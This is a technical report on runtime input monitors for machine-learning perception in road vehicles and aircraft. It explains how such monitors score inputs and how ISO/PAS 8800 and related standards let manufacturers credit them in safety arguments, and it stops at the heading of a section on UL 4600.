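# Runtime input monitors as safety measures in ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and EASA AI guidance

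## What a runtime input monitor is and what it means to credit one with safety

A runtime input monitor is a function that checks, during operation, whether a machine-learning model is receiving inputs on which it is reliable. Engineers add these monitors to neural networks that interpret camera, radar or laser data in cars, aircraft and robots. If an incoming image differs too much from the images used to train and test the model, the monitor flags it and another part of the system responds, for example by slowing the car or handing the landing back to the pilots.

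Monitors are needed because a vision network learns from labelled examples, whereas conventional software is written to a specification that testers can check it against. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists the problems this creates for safety engineers: they have no complete specification to verify against, they can hardly trace how the network arrived at an output, they cannot test every image that might occur, and they cannot take the network's confidence scores at face value, because wrong outputs often have high ones. Testing before release therefore leaves some risk, and monitors are one way to deal with it on the road or in the air.

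A manufacturer that installs a monitor usually wants to cite it in the argument that the product is safe. Safety credit is the reduction in risk, or in required assurance, that the manufacturer may claim for a measure in that argument. Three sources bear on how much credit a monitor can be given: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, UL 4600 for autonomous products, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance and proposed rules on AI.

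### A detector and its monitor

In a driverless car, for example, a camera might send 30 images a second to a neural network, which draws a box around each pedestrian it detects and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The planning software brakes in response to these boxes. In an aircraft on final approach, a similar network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera and outputs the positions of its corners, which the system uses to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the touchdown point. The most serious errors are missing a pedestrian and putting the runway outline in the wrong place, such as over a parallel taxiway.

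The monitor beside the detector computes a number s(x) for each image x and raises a flag when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. A low threshold catches more of the doubtful images but also stops the car unnecessarily more often. Even a threshold that lets 95 per cent of ordinary images pass flags one in twenty, which at 30 images a second is an average of 1.5 flags a second on a road where the detector works well. Designers can reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold, which lets more errors through, or by waiting for several flags in a row, which delays the response. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about seven metres during a half-second delay.

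A monitor's flag protects people only through the reaction to it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may be enough for the system to recognise the object. An aircraft cannot slowly approach a runway to get a better look, so the crew would more likely respond to a flag on the runway detector by relying on other instruments or breaking off the approach.

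In some machines, engineers can monitor for the dangerous event itself. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a robot platform in a factory that must never hit a person. Its monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. This does not work for emergency braking on the road, because a simple laser signal does not separate pedestrians from moving vehicles, and a car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. The camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart, but no one has a reliable formula for doing so, which is why engineers use a neural network. A monitor on the pedestrian detector therefore cannot test directly for a missed pedestrian and has to use a substitute, such as how unusual the image is or how much the model's output wavers.

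### How monitors score an input

Some monitors check the operating conditions or the raw image, others check the network's internal signals, and others check its output.

Range checks start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developers designed the system, expressed as limits on quantities the vehicle can measure. For the car, these might be a mapped area, a speed below 50 kilometres an hour, a minimum brightness and a visibility of at least 150 metres. For the aircraft, they might be a list of runways, a maximum distance and a band of approach angles. The score is the number of sensor readings outside their limits, and a single violation raises a flag. Engineers can read and test such a check line by line, but it is only as reliable as the readings. The National Academies describe a hypothetical driver-assistance system for freeways in daytime and good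 weather, which gets its position from satellite navigation but uses computer vision to judge the light and look for fog. If a learned component measures the fog, its mistakes can make the range check wrong too.

A larger gap lies inside the ODD's limits. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat the model as an approximation of the ODD that doesn't cover all of it. In their example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside it, but may still be out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model, meaning unlike the data on which the developers trained and tested it. In the running example, a person carrying a mattress across the street at noon in clear weather passes every range check, but the detector may never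 have had a similar training image.

Distance in feature space is an attempt to measure that kind of strangeness. A neural network turns an image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called features; write z for the list at some late layer. During development, engineers run the training images through the network and compute the average feature list μₖ for each class k (pedestrian, cyclist, background and so on), together with a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together. In operation the monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance, after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, from the new image to the nearest class:

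d²(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales the distance by how much the features ordinarily vary. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the average on the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. The same 2 units on the second feature give 2²/0.25 = 16, a high score because training images rarely differ that much from the average on that feature. To set the threshold, engineers compute d² for ordinary images kept out of training and choose a value that few of them exceed.

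This monitor can miss unfamiliar inputs because it relies on the network's learned features, and training rewards a network only for features that help with the task. The National Academies point out that if a new kind of object differs from the known ones in a respect that did not vary in the training data, the network may map it to the same place as a familiar object, so the distance stays small. They also recall a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. A monitor that uses such features misses the same differences the network does. Training on more varied data helps, but the National Academies see no guarantee that any data set contains every kind of variation that matters. Some related methods replace the distance with a record of which neurons were active in training. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*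 (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes one that stores these patterns in condensed form and counts the places where a new pattern deviates from them.

Reconstruction error needs no access to the detector at all. Engineers train a second network, an autoencoder, on the same kind of images. One half, E, squeezes the image into a short code; the other half, D, rebuilds the image from the code. The score is the difference between the original and the copy:

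r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The autoencoder can compress only patterns it has seen in training, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly. The threshold again comes from ordinary images held back for the purpose. The monitor can miss small objects because the score is summed over the whole frame. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high occupies 1,000 pixels, or 0.05 per cent of a two-megapixel image, so even a very poor reconstruction of that patch barely changes the score. The monitor can also miss unfamiliar images with little detail. An autoencoder may copy dense fog almost perfectly, even if it had no fog in training. And because the score doesn't depend on the detector, a brightly coloured new billboard can trigger the monitor while the detector finds every pedestrian in front of it.

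The distance and reconstruction monitors are both anomaly monitors, because they flag departures from a learned normal pattern. An uncertainty monitor works at the other end of the path, on an estimate of how unsure the model is about its output. The cheapest version takes the probabilities pₖ that the network assigns to the classes and computes their entropy:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With two classes, pedestrian and background, an even split gives an entropy of 1 bit and a 99 to 1 split gives 0.08. The monitor flags high values. To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks separately on the same task, for example ten. They run all ten on each image and subtract the average entropy of the individual outputs from the entropy of the averaged output. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree. If all ten give the pedestrian a probability of 0.5,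 the image is ambiguous but the networks agree, so the difference is zero. If five give 0.99 and five give 0.01, the average is still 0.5 but the difference is about 0.92 bits, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running one network several times on the same image with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Rahman and colleagues report that mutual information was a promising indicator of an upcoming crash in a driving simulator experiment.

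Uncertainty monitors miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. Rahman and colleagues note that deep networks often attach high confidence to wrong outputs when the data differ from the training set, which is when a monitor should help. Ensembles reduce this problem but do not remove it, because networks trained on the same images have the same gaps and can produce the same wrong answer. In many object detectors, each confidence score belongs to a box, so if the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, the monitor has no score to check. Some researchers have therefore trained an extra network to search the detector's internal features for objects it has missed.

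### Ordinary images and confident errors

These scores largely miss confident errors on inputs that resemble the training data. Suppose a woman in a grey coat steps onto a crossing in good light. The scene resembles thousands of training images, but the detector assigns the region she occupies to the background with a probability of 0.99. The range checks pass, the features lie near the centre of a known class, the autoencoder reconstructs the image well and the entropy is low. Hodge and colleagues allow for such errors in their picture of the ODD, which has holes inside the region the model covers where the model's structure or training choices have led to errors.

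Such errors are common enough to matter. Ferreira and colleagues cite an accuracy close to 91 per cent for the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, at the time of their survey. ImageNet's test images come from the same distribution as its training images, so the classifier got roughly nine in a hundred in-distribution images wrong. Classifying photographs is a different task from finding pedestrians, so the figure is weak evidence of how a particular car will perform, but it does show that a model can be wrong on in-distribution inputs.

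An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output, either. A detector trained on summer images may or may not recognise people in winter clothes, and the monitor flags the image in both cases. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches, and that the number of unfamiliar images it catches is a poor substitute. They still want the tests to cover each kind of threat, since a monitor that is good at detecting one can be bad at detecting another. These threats include objects of an unknown class, such as a dog for a network with no category for dogs, images degraded by rain or a failing sensor, and known objects in odd states, such as an overturned truck. Evasion attacks, in which someone deliberately alters the input to make the model fail, are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too.

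### Faults, diagnostic coverage and functional insufficiency

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, already gives car makers a way to credit devices that detect trouble during operation, and the same approach might be applied to runtime input monitors. The standard defines a safety measure as any activity or technical solution that avoids or controls failures or reduces their harm. A safety mechanism is a technical safety measure that detects, tolerates or controls faults or failures while the vehicle is in use, so that the function continues or the vehicle reaches a safe state. A design review is only a safety measure, while a circuit that detects a corrupted memory cell is also a safety mechanism.

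Diagnostic coverage puts a number on the mechanism. It is the share of a hardware element's failure rate λ that its safety mechanisms detect or control:

DC = λ(detected or controlled) / λ(total)

The hardware part of ISO 26262 distinguishes low, medium and high coverage, at 60, 90 and 99 per cent. For a memory chip with 100 failures per billion hours of operation, these classes leave 40, 10 and 1 failures uncaught. Engineers can defend such figures because they know how the hardware fails. For instance, a parity bit is an extra bit stored with each word of memory that reveals an error only when an odd number of bits have flipped, so engineers can calculate its coverage from how often single and double flips occur.

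A pedestrian detector that misses the man with the mattress has not suffered a fault in this sense. The processor computed correctly, the memory is intact, and every weight has the value that training gave it. After a restart, the same image would produce the same miss. There is also no failure rate to use as the denominator, because how often the error occurs depends on how often people carry mattresses across the road, which varies from street to street and is unrelated to component ageing.

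A gap in the training data resembles the systematic faults that ISO 26262 covers, such as programming errors, in that the resulting failures recur whenever the same conditions do. Sloppy data collection may well count as a development mistake. But a programming error is a departure from the specification, and "recognise every pedestrian" has no pixel-level specification from which the network could depart. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements separately in its published scope.

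The mattress example fits the concept of a functional insufficiency, which comes from ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing is broken. It stays hidden until some condition exposes it, such as a low sun behind the pedestrian or a load that hides the outline of a body. According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctioning behaviour of an AI system and extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies.

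An input monitor falls on both sides of this division. It resembles a safety mechanism in construction, since it watches the system in operation and triggers a safe reaction. It can even be one in the strict sense. If the camera develops dead pixels and the monitor flags the damaged images, it has detected a hardware fault, and engineers could calculate its diagnostic coverage for that failure in the usual way. But developers mostly hope it will help with functional insufficiencies, for which the 60, 90 and 99 per cent classes have no meaning. A comparable figure would be error coverage, the share of the model's hazardous errors on which the monitor raises a flag in time. This is defined much like diagnostic coverage, but nobody has a full list of the errors that make up its denominator.

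### Carrying a safety claim or supporting one

Suppose the safety target for the driverless car permits one dangerous miss per million encounters with pedestrians, and the detector alone makes ten per million in tests. If the manufacturer may count the monitor, and the monitor has an error coverage of 90 per cent, the calculated rate falls to one per million, which meets the target. The safety claim now depends partly on the monitor. If its coverage on real streets is only 50 per cent, because the errors there differ from those in the tests, the actual rate will be five per million and the claim will have been false when it was made.

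The manufacturer could also build an argument that reaches one in a million without the monitor, perhaps by combining a better detector with a radar and a separate braking function. The monitor would then play a supporting role. It could collect unusual images for retraining and help check that the argument's assumptions still hold. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims hold only for the defined ODD, so somebody or something has to notice when the car leaves it. Otherwise, the car is driving without a valid safety claim. This supporting role does not require the manufacturer to multiply the detector's error rate by a number from the monitor.

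For the runway detector, too, one can either count the monitor towards the required reliability or rely on the pilots and the other landing aids to achieve it. This report therefore examines whether each of the three documents allows part of the safety claim to rest on a monitor, or allows a monitor only to support a claim that rests on something else.

### The three documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 on 13 December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which it can issue sooner, and on a narrower consensus, than a full International Standard. The document is voluntary and binds a manufacturer only where a contract or a law refers to it. It applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and concentrates on machine learning. ISO explains in the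 introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document therefore offers principles that each project must use to build its own assurance argument. Its guidance also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so it can apply to a monitor that is itself a neural network if the manufacturer assigns safety requirements to that network. The 2024 edition is still current in late 2026, but ISO marked it for revision in February and on 7 October registered two parts of an International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and concepts and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* on general requirements. Their scope statements mention only "AI errors", so the vocabulary may change.

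UL 4600, or UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is also a voluntary standard. UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards organisation, published the first edition in April 2020 and the third, with examples for autonomous trucks, in March 2023. The ANSI web store lists the third as the most recent. The standard covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, which is why the car in the running example has no driver. With a responsible human at the wheel, much of the safety question would fall outside the standard. UL 4600 concerns the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL (2023) calls the standard goal-based and gives an example close to the pedestrian detector. UL 4600 does not require a developer to fit a laser sensor, but the developer must argue credibly that the vehicle will detect and classify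 the relevant objects within its ODD with whatever sensors it has. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), conformance involves both self-assessment and independent assessment.

Unlike the other two publishers, EASA is a regulator, with authority over aircraft certification in the European Union, but its guidance on AI is not yet binding. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on AI and machine learning, published in March 2024, is written for applicants and regulators (EASA 2024). It covers Level 1 applications, which enhance what humans can do, and Level 2 applications, in which people and AI systems work as a team and the system may take decisions automatically under human oversight. A runway detector that only shows the crew where the runway is would probably be Level 1.

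EASA published the proposed rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The notice contains detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, with means of compliance and guidance, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as the first step of a rulemaking task, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. NPA 2025-07 does not bind manufacturers because it is still a proposal, but an applicant with a runway detector has good reason to read it as a sign of what EASA will want to see.

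## ISO/PAS 8800: the monitor as an architectural measure around the model

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a manufacturer can count a runtime input monitor among the measures that reduce the risk from a model's errors, but has to argue how much the monitor contributes. ISO publishes only the contents list and opening pages free of charge. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), restates many of the requirements and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Hawkins is a safety-case specialist at the University of York and belongs to the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. None of the requirements he restates prescribes a monitor or gives one a fixed credit.

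### From the vehicle's safety target to a choice of measures

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level activities of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which supply the safety requirements for the AI system. For the driverless car, the vehicle-level team might turn its target of one dangerous miss per million encounters into a requirement in the form Hawkins uses for stop signs. The detector would have to find any pedestrian on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which the pedestrian is within 80 metres.

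At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, or 173 frames. A detector can meet the requirement by missing each pedestrian in eight or nine scattered frames, which hardly matters because the planner can rely on the others, or by missing one pedestrian in twenty in all 173 frames, which would be disastrous. Gaps in the training data tend to produce persistent misses, since the man with the mattress looks much the same from one frame to the next. A monitor would be most useful for these misses.

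According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates and other verifiable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, in which the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. Without a limit on how many misses the detector may make, developers cannot work out how many the monitor has to catch.

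Once the team has set a target, it asks how the detector could fall short of it. ISO/PAS 8800 contains a causal model of functional insufficiencies, from which ISO derives safety requirements and risk reduction measures. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes how poor development work weakens a safety-related property such as robustness, which then leads to wrong outputs. In the running example, the people who collected the training images recorded hardly anyone carrying a large load. As a result, the detector performs poorly on half-hidden bodies and classifies the man with the mattress as background, so the car does not brake.

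The team can intervene at several points. More images of people with loads would make the error less common. A radar could detect the man without the camera. A monitor could flag the unfamiliar shape and make the car slow down. The detector would still make the error, but it would be less dangerous. The requirements, as Hawkins summarises them, allow all of these measures. Each refined safety requirement has to trace either to a requirement, assumption or critical scenario from the vehicle level, or to a root cause or triggering condition of a functional insufficiency. For example, a requirement to flag 90 per cent of the frames in which a load hides more than half of a person could trace to the hidden outline.

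Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800, on deriving safety requirements, has a subclause on restricting the occurrence of "AI output insufficiencies", here the missing box around the man. Whether a monitor restricts their occurrence depends on where the team draws the boundary of the AI system. If the boundary encloses only the network, the monitor does not, because the network still returns no box. If it also encloses the monitor, the output becomes "no box, but do not rely on this frame", and the planner can respond to that. Hawkins includes image pre-processing within the boundary as well as the model.

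The next subclause covers metrics, measurements and threshold design. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the document, calls the derivation of thresholds "of utmost importance". A monitored detector needs at least two: the 95 per cent in the performance requirement and the monitor's own flagging threshold τ. They affect each other, since a lower τ might let the team accept a weaker detector but cause more needless stops. Hawkins treats such stops as a safety problem because they can cause rear-end collisions. The team therefore has to subtract the risk from false alarms from any safety benefit it claims for the monitor.

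The design requirements that Hawkins restates call for sufficient measures to ensure that the AI components meet their safety requirements and to reduce the risk from the errors they still make. These measures may be architectural, such as a second sensor, or part of development, such as a better training method, or both. A monitor mainly reduces the risk from remaining errors. The team must also argue that its chosen combination of measures is effective. On a plain reading, this does not require a separate figure for the monitor, although the team would need one if its overall figure depended on the monitor's share.

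Some risk will remain, so the team must identify any safety requirement that the AI system fails to meet, or meets only for some inputs, and report it to the developers of the surrounding system. For the pedestrian detector, the team might report that performance drops when a load hides more than half of the body. The vehicle team could respond with a lower speed near crossings, an extra sensor or a narrower ODD. If the vehicle team excludes dense fog from the ODD, the car will need a way to recognise it, so a limitation found in testing can create the need for a monitor.

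Monitoring can also inform development. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists functional insufficiencies found in operation among the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for deriving AI safety requirements. Ansys describes a similar process in Clause 14, on measures during operation, in which the manufacturer collects field data, looks for drift in the operating conditions and periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument. A monitor that only saves unusual images for this purpose has a secondary role in the safety argument.

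### What ISO/PAS 8800 calls these measures

Clause 10, on design, has one subclause for general requirements and another for examples of architectural and development measures. Annex G covers the same measures in about fifteen pages. Like the other seven annexes, it is informative, so it contains guidance but no requirements. An ISO draft dated August 2024 shows the headings inside Annex G, but the committee may have changed them before publication that December.

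| Technique | Heading in the August 2024 draft of Annex G | Group to which the heading belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Out of distribution data and its mitigation | Data distributions and their impacts on AI models |
| Uncertainty estimation | Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models | Training safety measures |
| Redundancy | Measures for architectural redundancy | Examples of architectural and development measures |
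| Monitoring of the surroundings | Dynamic environment monitoring | Monitoring and AI system modification |
| Plausibility checks | No heading of their own | None |

"Measure" is the accurate term for OOD detection and uncertainty estimation, since everything in the table falls under the annex title *Architectural and development measures for AI systems*. No heading calls either one a safety mechanism. The clause on operation has a subclause on "technical safety measures", which would suit a monitor that acts while the car is driving. ISO uses "safety mechanism" in the introduction, but only to state that the guidance covers AI used as one. For some simple AI techniques, ISO considers ISO 26262 alone sufficient.

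Uncertainty estimation appears among the training measures, which may surprise readers who think of it as a monitor. Engineers calibrate a detector by adjusting its scores so that, for instance, about 90 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a pedestrian. This improves the model before release. It becomes runtime monitoring only if the car acts on the score, for example by slowing down when a box scores between 0.3 and 0.6. A manufacturer that has only calibrated its detector has not yet installed an uncertainty monitor and should not claim credit for one.

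ISO/PAS 8800 adapts its redundancy patterns from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which covers detection and switching, supervision with constraints, and redundancy with diverse components. In a driverless car with detection and switching, a flag from the OOD monitor would transfer control from the planner to a simpler braking function. With supervision, the planner would keep control, but a conventional program would cap the speed so that the car could always stop within the distance its radar shows to be clear. A redundant design might run a radar-based detector beside the camera-based one and brake if either detected a pedestrian. Only the switching design depends on the monitor to detect a problem with the camera image.

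Parasoft, a vendor of software-testing tools, places plausibility checks in the post-processing part of the AI system, after the model. The neural network that Scholz and colleagues describe makes a good illustration. It controls an electric motor by estimating the sine and cosine of the rotor's angle from measured currents and voltages. Any real angle θ satisfies

sin²θ + cos²θ = 1

so a few lines of code can reject an impossible pair of outputs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.45 and fail the check. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.8 give exactly 1 and pass, even if the rotor is at a quite different angle. The check catches outputs that contradict themselves and misses outputs that are consistent but wrong. A comparable check on the pedestrian detector might reject a person who is four metres tall or who disappears between two frames, but a pedestrian who has never had a box gives it nothing to check.

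Scholz and colleagues use OOD detection as a measure during operation. Their case is easier than the driverless car's because the motor network's inputs consist of four electrical values, and engineers can map the normal range of four values far more thoroughly than that of a two-megapixel image. Success with an OOD monitor on a motor would therefore be weak evidence that a similar monitor works in a driverless car.

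### Two routes to credit

ISO/PAS 8800 treats malfunctions and functional insufficiencies separately, and a monitor can count as a safety measure against either. The manufacturer has to fulfil ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and what Hawkins calls "classic systematic faults". A monitor that flags images with dead pixels can count towards diagnostic coverage under that standard.

The case of the man with the mattress falls under ISO 21448. Under that standard, the team identifies triggering conditions, estimates how often they lead to harm and adds measures until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. Scholz and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 uses these acceptance criteria instead of the integrity levels used in ISO 26262. An OOD monitor falls mainly under ISO 21448.

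Diagnostic coverage does not carry over from one route to the other. In the August 2024 draft, the annex that adapts ISO 26262 to machine learning has headings for the system and software development parts but none for the hardware part, which contains the coverage classes. Scholz and colleagues explain that even for conventional software, ISO 26262 prescribes development and verification methods rather than failure-rate targets.

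The same monitor often needs both routes, because it can break down and it can also work perfectly and still miss an error. Let m be the detector's rate of dangerous misses, a the share of the time that the monitor and the car's reaction are working as designed, and c the error coverage. If breakdowns are unrelated to the detector's errors, the remaining rate is

r = m(1 − a·c)

With the earlier figures of ten dangerous misses per million encounters and 90 per cent error coverage, a monitor that is out of order for a thousandth of the time leaves 1.009 misses per million instead of 1. Misses rise far more, to 5 per million, if error coverage on real streets is only 50 per cent. ISO 26262 helps the manufacturer justify a, the fraction of time the monitor works, but the error coverage c has to come from the work on functional insufficiencies. For an OOD monitor, c is usually much harder to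 establish than a.

### An integrity level for the monitor

ISO 26262 gives safety requirements an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could still prevent it. Level D requires the most rigorous development. Requirements that need no ASIL are labelled QM, for quality management.

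A monitor can have an ASIL of its own. Its requirement might be to compute the score for every frame and send a flag to the planner within 100 milliseconds whenever the score exceeds τ. Engineers can specify this completely, test it, and protect it against memory errors and late messages, so they could develop it to ASIL D. That level would apply to the calculation and delivery of the flag, not to whether a high score indicates danger. An ASIL D monitor would correctly compute a small distance for the woman in the grey coat, so it would send no flag and the car would keep going.

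Sharing an ASIL between the monitor and the detector requires decomposition. Under Part 9 of ISO 26262, a team may split a safety requirement between redundant elements and develop some or all of them to a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. The split into D and QM is attractive for machine learning because it would put the most rigorous work into a small, checkable monitor and leave the large network at QM. For any split, the standard requires that each element be able to fulfil the original requirement by itself and that the elements be sufficiently independent. The targets for random hardware failures stay at the original level.

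*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues for this kind of split. It presents FAME, a monitor that checks the AI component against formal specifications at runtime, as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262. If the component fails silently, giving a wrong output with no sign of trouble, FAME is supposed to detect the failure and trigger a safe state, and so provide the necessary diagnostic coverage. The paper also claims that FAME contributes to ISO/PAS 8800 clauses on operational monitoring, risk control and human oversight. The ISO/PAS 8800 contents list has a clause on measures during operation, but no heading on human oversight.

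The argument is sound for errors that engineers can describe in a rule. A formal specification can require that a pedestrian detected in the last ten frames does not vanish from the next one, and a small program can check this reliably. But the original requirement is that the car must not drive on towards a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. To meet this requirement alone, the monitor would have to recognise every such miss, including pedestrians the detector has never detected. No rule about the detector's outputs can do this, and an OOD monitor can do it only when the scene looks unfamiliar. Under the standard's conditions, an OOD monitor can therefore hardly share the ASIL of the pedestrian requirement. It could share the ASIL of a narrower requirement, such as not acting on images from a damaged camera, if tests showed that it recognised the damage without help from the detector.

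Independence is harder to establish. Engineers have to look for cascading failures, in which one element causes the other to fail, and for common causes that disable both. A distance monitor that reads the detector's features shares the detector's camera, processor and network. An autoencoder has its own network, but usually the same camera and training images. Sharing training images is sometimes harmless, since an object absent from them may confuse the detector but also trigger the monitor. Labelling mistakes, however, can make both fail on the same person. If annotators overlooked seated people in thousands of images, the detector would learn to treat them as background, and the autoencoder would learn to reconstruct them as part of a normal street.

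*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design closer to what decomposition requires. A function monitor uses voting to detect inconsistencies between several different AI-based perception pipelines, and an anomaly monitor looks for unknown objects that the training data may not have contained. Whenever either monitor raises a flag, the vehicle records data for further development. Aslam and colleagues frame the design with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and aim for fail-operational behaviour, in which the vehicle keeps working safely after a failure.

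Voting can detect a pedestrian whom one pipeline misses, because the other pipelines are also built to detect pedestrians. It still fails when most pipelines make the same mistake, which is likely if they were all trained on the same images. A team that wanted to split an ASIL D requirement would have a better case with a camera pipeline and a separate radar channel that can brake the car on its own. The anomaly monitor could then cover some of the remaining cases, and the team would argue its contribution under ISO 21448.

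### The BSI stop-sign use case

Hawkins' example is a camera-based traffic sign detector in an autonomous vehicle, with safety requirements that focus on stop signs. The example addresses only errors from functional insufficiencies, on the assumption that other work covers hardware failures and systematic faults in the computing platform. The AI system pre-processes the image, draws boxes around objects and then classifies what is in each box.

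Besides requiring the detector to find stop signs in 95 per cent of frames, Hawkins sets requirements for false detections and position. When the planned path has no stop sign, the detector should report none, with a probability above 99 per cent per frame. At 30 frames a second, this still permits a false detection about every three seconds, so the vehicle should not brake on a single detection. The system architect can specify how many detections the vehicle needs before it acts. The system also has to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

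Hawkins translates these requirements into one measure that developers can use in training, mean average precision (mAP). It combines how many of the real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. Fit depends on the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted 20-pixel square sits five pixels to one side of the true square, the overlap is 300 pixels and the total area is 500, a ratio of 0.6. The detector must reach an mAP of at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. Because a detector can have a high mAP but still do poorly on one of the three requirements, the team has to justify that this threshold satisfies all of them.

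The training set contains about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, although the vehicle is meant for Britain. The team removes signs that British roads do not have and adds synthetic images of heavy rain because the set has too few. For verification, people not involved in development assemble a separate data set with extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog with partly hidden signs in low light. The selected model's mAP stays at 0.9 or above up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test scale.

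The pre-processing component is the closest thing in the design to a runtime input monitor. It "might also reject images" that are too dark or too noisy, or that show camera or sensor damage such as dead pixels, and a rejection could trigger a safe state in the surrounding system. Its main purpose is to ensure that the images reaching the model have certain properties. Darkness would count as a triggering condition under ISO 21448, while dead pixels are a hardware fault, so the filter would need both that standard and the route for hardware faults. Hawkins assigns it no safety requirement, test or error coverage, and does not relax the requirements on the detector because of it. The design has no OOD or uncertainty monitor.

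The safety argument in the use case therefore relies mainly on the detector's measured performance, with the filter as additional support. Hawkins presents only one iteration of the process, and monitors might have become more prominent in later ones. He suggests that poor test results could lead the team to limit the system to a certain level of fog. The car would then have to measure fog while driving and react before it became too thick. The safety claim would depend partly on this fog monitor, because the detector's test results would no longer apply beyond the limit.

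The use case shows that a team can work through the requirements it covers without an OOD monitor. It is weaker evidence that such a monitor is unnecessary, since Hawkins states that the example does not address every requirement and leaves out much of the work on operation. Traffic signs are also easier to detect than pedestrians, because regulations define what signs look like and a navigation map can indicate where to expect them.

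### Work on the next edition

The full International Standard that will succeed ISO/PAS 8800 is at an early stage. ISO first considered a second part in the same format as the 2024 document but abandoned that proposal on 16 March 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. The general requirements ISO registered in October 2026 are to be independent of any particular AI technology or application, and later parts may add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. Any further guidance on OOD monitors is more likely to appear in those later parts.

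Two ISO technical reports could affect monitors sooner, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Project pages from DIN, the German standards institute, give 2 June 2026 as the starting date for both. The same ISO working group on safety and artificial intelligence is responsible for them. The first could define something like error coverage for the first time, and the second could show manufacturers how to argue for a monitor if it includes a worked example with one. ISO technical reports do not set requirements, so neither would by itself oblige a manufacturer to install a monitor.

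## UL 4600: the monitor as a claim the safety case must defend

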